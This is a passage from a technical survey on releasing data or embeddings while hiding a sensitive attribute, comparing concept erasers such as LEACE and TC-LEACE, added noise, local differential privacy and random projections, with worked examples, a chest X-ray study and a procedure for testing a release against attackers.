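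The owner can estimate this loss before erasing anything. They calculate the association and the shares of pairs from a table of label counts. To find Δ, they train a linear classifier for y on the original embeddings, measure its AUROC among people with the same s, and calculate Δ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC). If Δ differs between the two attribute groups, a more general version of the formula uses a separate Δ for each. The estimate assumes that erasure does not change the AUROC within the groups, which is only approximately true.

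### The TC-LEACE procedure

Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), an alternative from He and colleagues, removes only the covariance with s among records that share a task label. The owner needs a sample of records labelled with both the task label and s.

1. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of all the records together.
2. Compute the covariance between the record and s separately for y = 0 and y = 1. This gives the vectors c₀ and c₁.
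3. Multiply both vectors by Σ^(−1/2) to express them in whitened coordinates. Together they span at most two directions.
4. Whiten each record, remove its components along these directions, and undo the whitening.

With P as the projection onto the directions from step 3, the release is

z = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).

The owner applies the same map to every record, so they do not need to know y or s for new people. In the example, c₀ and c₁ both point along x₂, and TC-LEACE keeps only the information in x₁.

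TC-LEACE is LEACE with two attributes to hide, s among people with y = 0 and s among people with y = 1. It is therefore the affine map that changes the data least while making both covariances zero. He and colleagues consider only binary labels. With more task labels and a binary s, the same steps would remove up to one direction per label, but each direction would be estimated from fewer records.

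On the fitting data, the covariance that remains is

Cov(z, s) = (r₁ − r₀) · Cov(z, y).

A linear attacker can therefore still predict s to the extent that the release predicts y. TC-LEACE may also lower task accuracy if the directions it removes overlap with the one that separates the task classes.

### Two forerunners

*Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Donini and colleagues, 2023) restricts PCA to directions in which demographic groups have equal averages. One variant applies this procedure only to records with y = 1. It is meant for fairness, so that a classifier trained on the result recognises positive cases equally often in each group. It places no constraint on records with y = 0, so s may remain predictable for those records.

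In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) use a method closer to TC-LEACE. They trained a neural network to send images and sound over a noisy channel, and fitted a separate LEACE map for each task label. The receiver does not have y for new data, so it first predicts y and then uses the map for that label. TC-LEACE avoids this step by using one map for all labels.

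In Eid and colleagues' test on face images, where the task was to detect smiling and the hidden attribute was sex, the attacker was right in 54.8% of cases. Guessing from y alone would be right in 58.0%. This result does not establish their conclusion that the release reveals no more than the task prediction does, because accuracy below the label-only level does not rule out conditional leakage. It is also unclear how much the erasure contributed, since in a separate comparison the attacker's accuracy was still 55.3% with every privacy component off.

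When Eid and colleagues applied the maps only after training, task accuracy was 60.7% instead of 86.3%. A study by He and colleagues found much smaller losses on the same face collection, so the large drop is probably due more to the network Eid and colleagues used than to erasure after training.

### The chest X-ray study

He and colleagues tested TC-LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain air from around the lung. A pneumothorax is visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so a is about 0.77. An attacker who knows only the diagnosis can reach an AUROC of 0.886.

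Classifiers are known to use the tube as a shortcut for the diagnosis. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that detected pneumothoraces with an AUROC of 0.94 if the patient had a tube but only 0.77 otherwise, although the untreated cases are the life-threatening ones. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) reports an even larger effect in a classifier trained on data where tube and diagnosis were strongly associated. Its AUROC was 0.995 when it compared sick patients with a tube to healthy patients without one, but 0.226 on the reverse pairs, where it usually ranked the healthy patient above the sick one. An eraser that preserves the shortcut could therefore seem more useful than it is.

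He and colleagues computed embeddings with three models and split the data by patient. They fitted the erasers and task classifiers on one group of patients, trained the attackers on erased embeddings from a second group, and tested everything on a third. Each attack used either logistic regression or a neural network, whichever did better on validation data. The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO, a model for chest X-rays.

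| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker without y | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, attacker with y (conditional AUROC) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The LEACE release passed two common privacy checks. In the first, a linear classifier for the tube had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 when trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser. LEACE guarantees this result, so it is no evidence about new patients. In the second, the attack without y reached 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still predict who had a tube with an AUROC of 0.771, where guessing would give 0.5. Relying on the second check would also have meant choosing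 the wrong eraser, because TC-LEACE scores worse on it even though its conditional leakage is about the same.

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUROC by 0.176. Pairs of images with different tube status accounted for 0.128 of this loss. The formula had predicted 0.146 for these pairs from the original embeddings, somewhat too high because the averages are only approximately equal for new patients. As the formula implies, the damage was greatest for pneumothoraces with a tube. The linear classifier's AUROC for distinguishing them from images with neither condition fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. The neural network lost only 0.021 overall, because LEACE had hidden the association from linear classifiers without removing it from the data.

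With TC-LEACE, the linear loss was 0.042, or 76% less. Only part of this advantage comes from keeping the association with the tube. On images without a tube, where the shortcut doesn't help, the linear classifier detected pneumothoraces with an AUROC of 0.854 after TC-LEACE and 0.808 after LEACE.

The results were slightly less favourable for the other two models, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP. TC-LEACE again cut the linear loss by about three quarters, but its conditional AUROC was higher than LEACE's by 0.025 and 0.023. Both differences were within the margin of 0.0785 that He and colleagues had set before the main experiment, based on attacks on shuffled attribute labels.

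### Too few tubes without a pneumothorax

Only 170 images show a tube but no pneumothorax. Each run had about 100 of them for fitting the eraser, which is very few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. Among patients without a pneumothorax, logistic regression predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.651 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.608 after LEACE.

The shortage also affected the choice of attacker. The validation data contained between one and nine such images, too few to compare attackers by conditional AUROC, so He and colleagues used the ordinary AUROC, which sometimes selected the weaker attacker. For BiomedCLIP with LEACE, the selected attackers had a conditional AUROC of 0.648, but the neural network alone reached 0.731.

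An owner who releases a fixed set of labelled records can avoid part of the estimation problem by fitting the eraser on those same records. In an exploratory test on RAD-DINO embeddings, logistic regression did no better than guessing under either label after TC-LEACE (0.502 and 0.483), but reached 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. The neural network also did clearly worse after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (conditional AUROC of 0.655 versus 0.740). He and colleagues did not measure task accuracy, and they trained the attackers on records outside the fitted set.

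### How orthogonalisation added leakage

In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) proposed a different eraser for chest X-ray embeddings. It fits a linear regression that predicts each embedding from the protected attributes, subtracts the prediction and releases the remainder. For one binary attribute, this is the same as shifting the group averages as in the last section, so it requires knowing s for every released record. In one set of embeddings, this lowered the AUROC for predicting sex from 0.979 to 0.507, but Weber and colleagues tested only linear predictors.

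He and colleagues applied it to the tube and found that it increased conditional leakage. For a neural network given the diagnosis, the conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 with DINOv2 and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP.

The example with a = 0.4 shows how this can happen. Suppose the record contains only x₁, which reveals nothing about s beyond what y reveals. x₁ averages 1.4 for s = 1 and 0.6 for s = 0, so orthogonalisation lowers it by 0.8 for everyone with s = 1. Among people with the same task label, this creates a new difference between the attribute groups and raises the conditional AUROC from 0.5 to 0.71. LEACE cannot add information in this way because it computes the release from the record alone, whereas orthogonalisation also uses s.

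### The test on 85 pairs of face attributes

The X-ray study covers a single pair of labels with a very strong association. To see how the results depend on the association a, He and colleagues used CelebA, which contains 202,599 face images with 40 labelled attributes such as "smiling" and "heavy makeup". They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the one to hide. Of these pairs, 85 had enough images for every combination of the two attributes. The associations ranged from 0 to 0.68 in absolute value, and most were weak. They used embeddings from four general-purpose models and tested their hypotheses on people whose images they had not examined before.

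LEACE gave almost no protection against neural networks. Averaged over the 85 pairs, a linear attacker without y reached an AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554 on new images, depending on the model, and a neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903. The conditional AUROC was 0.860 to 0.900, so by this measure over 90% of the original conditional leakage remained.

The formula for accuracy loss worked well for linear classifiers. Its estimates from the original embeddings were off by about 0.003 on average, compared with 0.014 for a regression that used only the strength of the association. But the formula greatly overestimated the loss for neural networks, which lost almost no accuracy.

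He and colleagues' main hypothesis about TC-LEACE was that it would reduce the linear loss on comparisons between people with different attributes, averaged over all pairs. The loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but the reduction was not statistically significant after correction for twelve tests (p-values of 0.056 to 0.109, against a threshold of 0.05). Conditional leakage was slightly lower than with LEACE.

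The benefit of TC-LEACE varied with the strength of association, which the average does not show. For the most strongly associated third of pairs (above 0.11), TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. For the middle third it made almost no difference, and for the weakest third it was slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. This breakdown was not one of the confirmatory tests, but it agrees with the theory and the X-ray results, so TC-LEACE is worth considering mainly for strongly associated labels.

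### When to erase globally anyway

If the owner releases y along with z, global erasure cannot prevent someone from imputing the sensitive attribute from y. In that case, erasing within labels is the better choice when y and the sensitive attribute are strongly associated.

The decision is harder if the owner releases z without y and will not accept even what y would reveal about the sensitive attribute. The owner may have good reason to refuse this, since Stadler and colleagues warn that a release can lead to discrimination even if it reveals nothing beyond the task label. TC-LEACE is unsuitable for this owner because it is designed to preserve the association between y and the sensitive attribute.

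LEACE is not sufficient either if recipients can use neural networks. In the X-ray study, a neural network trained to detect pneumothoraces in the LEACE release produced scores that ranked patients by tube status with an AUROC of 0.880, almost as high as the diagnosis itself allows. The owner would need a nonlinear global eraser and would have to accept the classification errors it causes. If the tube is completely hidden, the bound e₀ + e₁ ≥ |a| implies that the error rates for images with and without a tube must add up to at least 0.77.

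Global erasure also lets the owner release data without choosing a task in advance or having both y and s for the same records. It is less affected when few records have a particular combination of labels. If y and s are almost unrelated, the two linear methods lose about the same amount of utility, and LEACE is simpler.

Neither method is adequate against nonlinear attackers. He and colleagues did not develop a nonlinear eraser that works within task labels, and they suggest access restrictions and data use agreements instead. An owner could try to build such an eraser by applying a penalty such as the MMD separately to the records with each label. That would require enough records in every combination of y and s to compare whole distributions, and the X-ray data had too few even to compare averages.

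## Adding noise or projecting at random instead

An owner needs labelled records to fit any of the transforms described so far. Adding random noise to a record, or multiplying it by a random matrix, requires no labels, but neither method distinguishes what the recipient needs from what the owner wants to hide.

### What equal noise does to both labels

Suppose a record has two features. The first is 2 higher on average for people with y = 1, the second is 2 higher on average for people with s = 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Each feature then predicts its label with an AUROC of Φ(2/√2) = 0.921.

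The owner now adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 to both features. Variances add, so the standard deviation within each group rises to √(1 + 4) = 2.24, while the differences in averages stay at 2. Both AUROCs fall to Φ(2/√10) = 0.736. A learned projection would release only the first feature, keeping the task AUROC at 0.921 and reducing the attacker's to 0.5.

An owner who knew which feature carried s could add noise to that feature only. But identifying it requires the same labels as fitting a projection, and once the owner has identified it, deleting it would be simpler than adding noise.

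Noise protects even less if many features carry the attribute, and an embedding can have hundreds of such features. If an attacker adds up nine features like the second one, each with its own noise, the difference in averages becomes nine times as large but the standard deviation only three times as large, so the AUROC rises from 0.736 to 0.971.

### The scheme of Agrawal and Srikant

Agrawal and Srikant (2000), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, asked whether a recipient could build an accurate classifier without seeing anyone's exact values. Their method lets the recipient recover the distribution of each feature, which is enough to train a decision tree. Kargupta, Datta and colleagues (2003), in *On the Privacy Preserving Properties of Random Data Perturbation Techniques*, describe the steps:

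1. The owner adds a random number to each value x_i, drawn from a uniform or normal distribution. The owner releases the sums w_i and the distribution of the noise.
2. The recipient starts with an estimate f in which all original values are equally likely.
3. For each w_i, the recipient applies Bayes' rule. The probability that the original value was v is proportional to P(noise = w_i − v) · f(v).
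4. The recipient averages these probabilities over all records to get a new estimate f, and repeats step 3 until f hardly changes.

Suppose that 75% of people are 30 years old and 25% are 50, and that the noise is −20, 0 or +20 with equal probability. The released ages are then 10 (25% of people), 30 (33%), 50 (33%) and 70 (8%). A released age of 10 must belong to a 30-year-old and a released age of 70 to a 50-year-old. People of either age are equally likely to produce each of the other two values, so the recipient divides those records between the two ages according to the current estimate. If f is the estimated share of 30-year-olds, each round replaces it with 0.25 + 0.667f. Starting at 0.5, the estimate moves to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.68, and converges to the correct 0.75.

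In the same example, however, the released value reveals the exact age of a third of the people. For the rest, anyone who has reconstructed the distribution can guess "30" and be right three times out of four.

The scheme also limits the recipient to algorithms that use the distribution of one feature at a time, such as decision trees, as Chen and Liu (2010) point out in *Geometric Data Perturbation for Privacy Preserving Outsourced Data Mining*. Most other methods depend on how a record's features relate to each other.

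### Filtering the noise out again

Agrawal and Srikant's scheme adds independent noise to each feature. The features are usually correlated, and an attacker can use the correlation to remove some of the noise. In an extreme case, a person's record contains the same number 100 times, each with fresh noise. Averaging the 100 values leaves only a tenth of the noise.

Kargupta and colleagues turned this idea into a general attack called spectral filtering. It works on N released records with M features each.

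1. Calculate the noise variance σ² from the published noise distribution.
2. Calculate the range of eigenvalues that pure noise would produce. For large data sets, random matrix theory puts them between σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))².
3. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the released records.
4. Attribute the eigenvalues inside the range to noise, and the larger ones to the data.
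5. Project every released record onto the eigenvectors that belong to the data. If V has these eigenvectors as its columns, the estimate of the original record is VVᵀz.

The filter works because the noise spreads evenly over all M directions, while real data often vary mainly in a few. If five of 35 directions account for nearly all the variance in the data, dropping the other 30 removes six sevenths of the noise variance and little of the data's.

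Kargupta and colleagues tested the filter on an artificial data set with 300 records and 35 features that followed sine, square and triangular waves. By the formula in step 2, the eigenvalues of the noise should lie between 0.43σ² and 1.80σ². The filter accurately separated these from the eigenvalues of the original data, and its estimates closely followed the original values. It also recovered the waveform of a real audio recording when the signal was only slightly stronger than the noise.

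Smooth waves are an easy case for the attack, which works only on data with a few strong directions, each with more variance than the largest noise eigenvalue. An owner can defeat the attack by adding more noise, but this also hides whatever the recipient needed from the weaker directions.

An attacker can infer s without reconstructing the record by training a classifier on noisy releases with known values of s. The classifier will find the weighted sum in which the noise cancels best, as in the example with nine features.

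### Noise with a guarantee

Spectral filtering shows that noise can look heavy and still protect very little. Local differential privacy, which Stadler and colleagues compared with least-privilege learning, offers a way to calculate how much is enough. In the usual base e, it requires that, for any two records x and x′ and any set S of possible releases,

P(z in S given x) ≤ e^ε · P(z in S given x′).

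Hamm uses a standard construction. The owner first limits the length of every vector to 1, for example by dividing long vectors by their own length and all others by a fixed threshold. Any two vectors are then at most 2 apart. This largest possible distance is the *diameter*, Δ. The owner then adds a random vector ξ whose probability density is proportional to

exp(−ε‖ξ‖/Δ).

To see why this works, take a release z and two vectors g and g′ that could have produced it. The noise would have been z − g or z − g′. By the triangle inequality, the lengths of these noise vectors differ by at most the distance between g and g′, which is at most Δ. The two densities therefore differ by at most a factor of e^ε.

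The noise points in a random direction, and its average length in K dimensions is KΔ/ε. For Δ = 2 and ε = 1, this is 40 in 20 dimensions and 1,122 in the 561 dimensions of the HAR motion data, while the signal's length is at most 1.

The guarantee limits how well anyone can predict a balanced binary attribute from the release. The highest possible accuracy is e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| ε | Highest possible accuracy | Average noise length, 20 dimensions | Average noise length, 561 dimensions |
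|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 400 | 11,220 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 40 | 1,122 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 8 | 224 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 4 | 112 |

This covers much more than a learned projection does. It holds for every attribute, including those nobody has thought of, and for all attackers, whether or not they use neural networks. It also holds for every person, however unusual, whereas a projection fitted to one population may fail on another.

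The same limit applies to the recipient's predictions of y. At ε = 1, with noise 40 times as long as the signal, the actual accuracy will be much lower than 73.1%.

The guarantee also weakens as a phone sends more readings from the same person. For ten readings, each with ε = 1, the combined guarantee is only ε = 10.

With weak noise, the formal limit no longer prevents attribute inference. At ε = 10, it allows an attacker to go from guessing an attribute to being nearly certain of it. Whether an attack succeeds then depends on the data. Because the noise is equally strong in all directions, an attribute that separates people widely will remain visible.

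In the more common, central form of differential privacy, a trusted party holds all the records. Hamm points out that this form hides whether a person's record was included, but does not stop others from inferring that person's attributes from data released about them.

### Combining noise with a learned filter

A learned filter hides a chosen attribute well but doesn't guarantee protection for others. Noise guarantees protection for all attributes but hides the chosen one less well. Hamm therefore combined the minimax filter with noise. The owner can either filter the record, limit its length and then add noise, or limit its length, add noise and then filter the result. Both orders satisfy local differential privacy. In the second, filtering cannot weaken the guarantee because the data are already protected.

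Filtering the data before adding noise usually reduces the noise required. Hamm explains this by the shape of the data. Suppose the task is to recognise activities and the owner wants to hide identity. If data from different people doing the same activity are further apart than data from one person doing different activities, removing the differences between people shrinks the diameter of the data, so less noise is needed. If the activities are further apart than the people, the diameter stays about the same.

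The noise also grows with the number of dimensions. Its variance along any direction is (M + 1)(Δ/ε)² when it is added to M features, and (K + 1)(Δ/ε)² when it is added after a reduction to K dimensions. If the filter has perpendicular columns of length 1, filtering before adding noise therefore multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by √((K + 1)/(M + 1)). With K = 20, this factor is 0.19 for the motion data (561 features), 0.29 for the face images (256) and 0.63 for the speech data (52).

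Hamm's results fit this pattern. Filtering first gave better task accuracy on faces and motion, while on speech the order made little difference. Hamm attributes the exception to the distribution of the speech data, but the small number of features may be enough to explain it.

The experiments compared the minimax filter with PCA, using both orders and values of 1/ε from 0 (no noise) to 10. Without noise, all four combinations served the task about equally well, with the minimax filter slightly ahead. The attacker's results differed greatly:

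- **After the minimax filter**, the attacker's accuracy stayed close to chance at every noise level, including zero.
- **After PCA without noise**, the attacker was right in about 80% of cases for gender in the face images, 50% for the speaker and 30% for the person carrying the phone. Preventing this took an ε of about 10 or less, and that much noise destroyed the task accuracy.

At ε = 10, the formal guarantee provides practically no protection, yet the noise had already ruined the PCA release. Adding a little noise to a minimax filter, as Hamm suggests, also provides differential privacy only in name. Almost all the protection comes from the filter, which Hamm tested only against logistic regression.

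The one good reason to add the noise before filtering is that a learned filter can reveal something about its training records. If the people in the training data add noise to their own records first, the guarantee also covers the training of the filter. An owner who trains the filter on public data does not have this problem.

### What random projection preserves

In a random projection, the owner fills the matrix W with random numbers and releases z = Wᵀx, using the same W for every record. If the entries have mean 0 and variance 1/K, the squared distance between two releases on average equals the squared distance between the original records. Many methods, such as clustering and support vector machines, depend mainly on distances, so they may still work on the releases.

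The *Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* states how many columns are enough to preserve all distances at once. For N records, some linear map changes every squared distance by at most a fraction τ if

K ≥ 4 ln N / (τ²/2 − τ³/3).

Chen and Liu show that the formula requires many columns. For 1,000 records, it requires over half a million for an error of 1%, about 6,000 for 10%, and 332 even for 50%. The lemma therefore doesn't help an owner who wants to reduce 561 features to 20.

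A single distance is easier to preserve than all of them. With normally distributed entries, the squared distance between two given records has a relative standard deviation of √(2/K), or 32% for K = 20. This error may be acceptable if the classes are far apart but too large if they are close.

The effect on labels is easiest to calculate for whitened data. Assume that the spread within each group is 1 in every direction, and that two groups have averages a distance D apart. A projection onto K random perpendicular directions keeps, on average, a fraction K/M of the squared distance D². The spread in each direction remains 1. The separation therefore shrinks from D to about

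D · √(K/M).

The formula doesn't depend on the label, so it applies to both y and s. If K is a fifth of M, a separation of 2 becomes 2/√5 = 0.89 and the AUROC falls from 0.921 to 0.736. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 produced the same drop in the first example. In whitened data, a random projection has the same average effect on the separation as noise with a variance of M/K − 1.

Results vary from matrix to matrix. With K = 20 and M = 100, the remaining fraction of D² averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.06. An owner could draw many matrices and keep one that happens to hide s, but choosing it requires labels, and RUCA finds a better matrix directly.

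If the data are not whitened, features with a large variance dominate the random sums. Labels that cause large differences between records then remain easier to predict from the projected data than others, but the owner cannot control which labels these are. In the RUCA experiments, random projection was never the best choice when releasing nothing was also an option.

### Rotations and how to undo them

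Liu, Kargupta and Ryan (2006), in *Random Projection-Based Multiplicative Data Perturbation for Privacy Preserving Distributed Data Mining*, consider several organisations that want a third party to analyse their combined data without seeing the raw records. The organisations could simply all multiply their records by the same secret rotation matrix. This preserves every distance and angle exactly, and infinitely many combinations of data and rotation could have produced the same release.

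But a rotation changes the orientation of the data, not their shape. After whitening, the four phone records from the first example were (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), the corners of a square. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0, −1.41), (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), a square standing on one corner. The two new features are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is 0, the other is not. An attacker who believes the original features were independent can turn the square until its sides line up with the axes. This recovers the records, except that the attacker doesn't know which feature is which or whether a sign has changed.

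*Independent component analysis* (ICA) does this for any number of features. Liu and colleagues list the conditions under which it works:

- The original features are statistically independent.
- At most one of them follows a normal distribution. A cloud of normally distributed points is round after whitening, so no orientation stands out.
- The release has at least as many columns as there are original features.
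- The matrix has full column rank, so that it does not merge any features.

The attack was demonstrated on four audio signals with 8,000 samples each. ICA recovered the basic shape of all four after they were mixed with a random 4 × 4 matrix.

They propose releasing fewer columns. They prove that if M ≥ 2K − 1 and the owner draws the entries of the matrix independently from a continuous distribution, no linear method can isolate any of the original features. To isolate one, an attacker would have to divide the M features into two groups whose weight vectors are linearly independent of each other. With at least 2K − 1 features, one group must have K or more. Its weight vectors span the entire K-dimensional space, so the other group's vectors cannot be independent of them. When Liu and colleagues mixed the four audio signals into two, ICA recovered none of them.

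Chen and Liu consider ICA a limited threat even to rotations, because features in real data sets are rarely independent. An attacker also needs to know the distribution of each original feature to tell the recovered features apart and restore their scale. Chen and Liu propose simulating the attack on many random rotations and choosing one that withstands it. They also shift the data by a random vector, because a rotation hardly moves records near its centre.

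All of this concerns reconstruction of the original values, but an attacker who wants to predict s and has labels for some releases can train a classifier on the rotated data. Chen and Liu trained a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel on twelve public data sets before and after rotation, and its accuracy did not change on any of them. They present this as evidence of utility, but the same calculation applies to any label, including s. A rotation therefore gives no protection against the attacker in task-specific data release.

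### When the attacker knows the matrix or some records

The secret matrix may leak, for example if one of the organisations passes it to the third party. If K is smaller than M, knowing the matrix still does not determine the record, because there are fewer equations than unknowns. Liu and colleagues prove that, for M ≥ 2K − 1, every equation an attacker can form contains at least K unknown values.

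The attacker can still estimate the values by multiplying the release by the transposed matrix. The estimate of feature x_i is correct on average, and its variance is approximately

(2/K) x_i² + (1/K) · (sum of the squares of all other features).

Suppose a record has 100 features, all equal to 1, and the release has 50 columns. The attacker's estimate of each feature then has a standard deviation of 1.4, which is larger than the feature's value. But if one feature is 10 instead of 1, the attacker's estimate of it has a standard deviation of only 2.4, so unusually large values are poorly protected. An attacker who knows how the features are correlated could estimate them more accurately.

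Data with few possible values are at much greater risk. In an example by Liu and colleagues, a record consists of three yes-or-no answers, coded as 1 and 0, and the released number is their sum weighted by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A release of 0.9 means that all three answers are yes. The eight possible records give eight different sums, so anyone who knows the weights can work out the whole record from a single number.

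An attacker who knows some original records can calculate the matrix. Chen and Liu explain that for a rotation combined with a shift, M + 1 known records are enough if M of them are linearly independent. Subtracting one of the records from the others removes the shift, and the remaining M equations determine the rotation, which the attacker can then reverse for everyone. The attacker first has to match the known records to their released versions, but the preserved distances help, especially if the records are outliers. Chen and Liu therefore add some noise to the rotated data, so that the attacker can only estimate the rotation by regression.

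The same approach reveals the matrix of a random projection, although the attacker cannot fully reverse it if K is smaller than M.

*Differential Privacy with Compression* (Zhou, Ligett and Wasserman, 2009) criticises the privacy analysis of Liu and colleagues for showing only that the equations have no unique solution. This gap matters to an owner who wants to hide s, because a single weighted sum of 561 features can be enough to predict a person's sex even though it reveals little about any one feature.

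The tests of utility also illustrate the link between the two labels. Liu and colleagues reduced 600 time series from 60 values to 10, and a clustering algorithm still sorted them into six types with an error rate of 4.33%. On a small set of flower measurements, reducing four features to two lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 94.67% to 86.67%. Always guessing the more common class would be right 66.67% of the time, so the classifier kept about 70% of its advantage over guessing. An attacker could expect to keep a similar share of that advantage when predicting a sensitive attribute whose classes are similarly well separated.

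### When random projection gives differential privacy

Without added noise, random projection in the form discussed so far does not satisfy differential privacy, even though the projection is random. Two people with identical records have identical releases, and changing one of the records makes the releases differ. An observer can therefore tell the two situations apart with certainty, which differential privacy does not allow for any finite ε.

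Using a new secret matrix for every record would avoid this, but would also make the release useless for most tasks. If the matrix entries are normally distributed, the distribution of z then depends only on the length of the record.

The positive results are about a different operation, which mixes people instead of features. The owner of a table X, with N people and M features, releases a table with far fewer rows. Each released row is a weighted sum of all N records, with random weights that the owner keeps secret. If the weights are normally distributed, each released row follows a normal distribution that depends on the original data only through XᵀX, the matrix of sums of products of the features. A recipient can estimate this matrix from the released rows, which is enough for PCA or linear regression.

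Zhou and colleagues proved that this can satisfy a form of differential privacy, but under restrictive conditions. No feature may be close to a linear combination of the others, and the owner has to discard unusual results and draw new weights. For the release to be both private and useful for PCA, the number of features, M, also has to grow more slowly than N^(1/6) in the worst case, where N is the number of people. For a million people, N^(1/6) is 10. The bound is a growth rate rather than an exact limit, but it suggests that the result does not cover embeddings with hundreds of dimensions.

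Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Normal Distributions Indistinguishability Spectrum and its Application to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, calculate the privacy of this method exactly. They use the common version of differential privacy with a second parameter, δ. For any two tables that differ by one person, and any set S of results,

P(result in S given one table) ≤ e^ε · P(result in S given the other) + δ.

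The privacy of person i depends on a single number, the *leverage*

h = x_iᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_i.

The leverage of person i is the share of the variation in one particular direction that comes from that person alone. It lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all N people add up to M. If only one person in the table has a certain rare disease, that person's leverage is 1. Without them, the disease's column would be all zeros, so anyone could tell from the released rows whether they were included.

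For a release with two rows, the formula of Wei and colleagues simplifies to

δ = h · exp(−(1 − h)(ε − ln(1 − h))/h).

With ε = 1, δ is 0.09 for a person with a leverage of 0.5 and about 0.000005 for a person with a leverage of 0.1, so people whose data stands out less are better protected.

An owner cannot assume that everyone in the table has low leverage, so Wei and colleagues add M artificial records. Each has the value √λ in one feature and 0 in all others. This is the same as adding normally distributed noise with variance λ to every released number. If no real record is longer than 1, every real person's leverage is then at most 1/λ.

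The exact formula requires much less noise. For 100 released rows, ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, it gives λ of about 37, compared with 281 under an older bound that Wei and colleagues use for comparison. The owner can sometimes reduce the noise further by first running a differentially private test of whether the data vary enough in every direction to keep all leverages low.

This method suits an owner who wants to publish data for training linear models and can include y as one of the columns. It cannot replace a release of individual records. No released row belongs to any one person, so the recipient cannot use the rows to predict y for particular people. The method also does not hide how s relates to the other features in the population, so anyone who knows a person's features from another source can use that relationship to impute s.

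### Choosing between the methods

An owner with one agreed task, one named attribute and a labelled sample should start with a learned projection or eraser, because noise and random projection weaken the task as much as the attribute. Local noise makes sense if the owner cannot list everything that needs protection and the task can tolerate a large loss of accuracy. Random projection of features can save storage or bandwidth, but an owner should not rely on it to protect s.

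| Method | Labels needed | What it guarantees | Against whom | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned projection or eraser | s, and for many methods also y | With LEACE, equal averages for all values of s in the fitting data; with RUCA at a finite privacy weight, nothing | Linear predictors, for convex losses | Often small for the task, but other attributes remain exposed |
| Local noise | None | The odds of any attribute change by at most a factor of e^ε | Every attacker, for a single release | At ε = 1 in 20 dimensions, noise averages at least 40 times the length of the signal |
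| Minimax filter with noise | s and y | The same as local noise | The same as local noise; for s, tests also show protection against logistic regression | Less noise if the owner filters first, but still heavy at small ε |
| Rotation | None | Nothing about s | Nobody who can train on labelled releases | No loss of accuracy for methods based on distances |
| Random projection of features | None | No unique solution for the record if K < M and the values are continuous; nothing about s | Attackers who try to recover exact values | In whitened data, the separation for every label shrinks by about √(K/M) |
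| Random mixing of people, with noise | None | Differential privacy for each person's participation | Every attacker | No individual records, and mainly suited to linear methods |

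## Testing a release before it goes out

A learned projection or eraser has no practical guarantee against nonlinear attackers, and any guarantee against linear attackers covers only the records used to fit it. An owner who relies on one therefore has to try attacking the data before releasing it.

### The procedure

1. Divide the people into three groups. All records of one person go into the same group, and so do people whose records depend on each other, such as the holders of a joint bank account.
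2. Fit the transform on the first group, then leave it unchanged.
3. Apply it to the second group and train new attackers on the releases. Set part of this group aside for choosing the attackers' settings. If y will go out with the release, give it to the attackers too.
4. Apply the transform to the third group, and measure there how well the attackers predict s and how well a recipient's model predicts y.
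5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a quarter, half and all of the second group's records.
6. Repeat them once more with the values of s shuffled at random. The results show how far from chance an attacker can land by luck.

He and colleagues used a similar plan for their chest X-rays. In each of five rounds, they used about 58% of the patients to fit the eraser and the task classifiers, 14% to train attackers, 8% to choose settings and 20% for testing.

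If the same person's records are in both the attacker's training data and the test data, the attacker can learn to recognise the person and infer the attribute from their identity. Chen and colleagues split the motion data of 24 people by recording session, so everyone appeared in both sets. This overlap is unavoidable when identity is the secret, because an attacker can learn to recognise people only from examples of them. But when the secret is gender, some of the 80% to 84% accuracy of their new attackers may come from recognising people whose gender was already known, so accuracy could be lower for people outside the training data.

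A test result applies only to the particular transform tested. Chen and colleagues trained each neural filter three times. For the filter called BDQ, the new attacker identified people with an average accuracy of 31.9%, plus or minus 12.8 points. An owner who retrains a filter after testing it, even on the same data, should therefore test it again.

### How hard to attack

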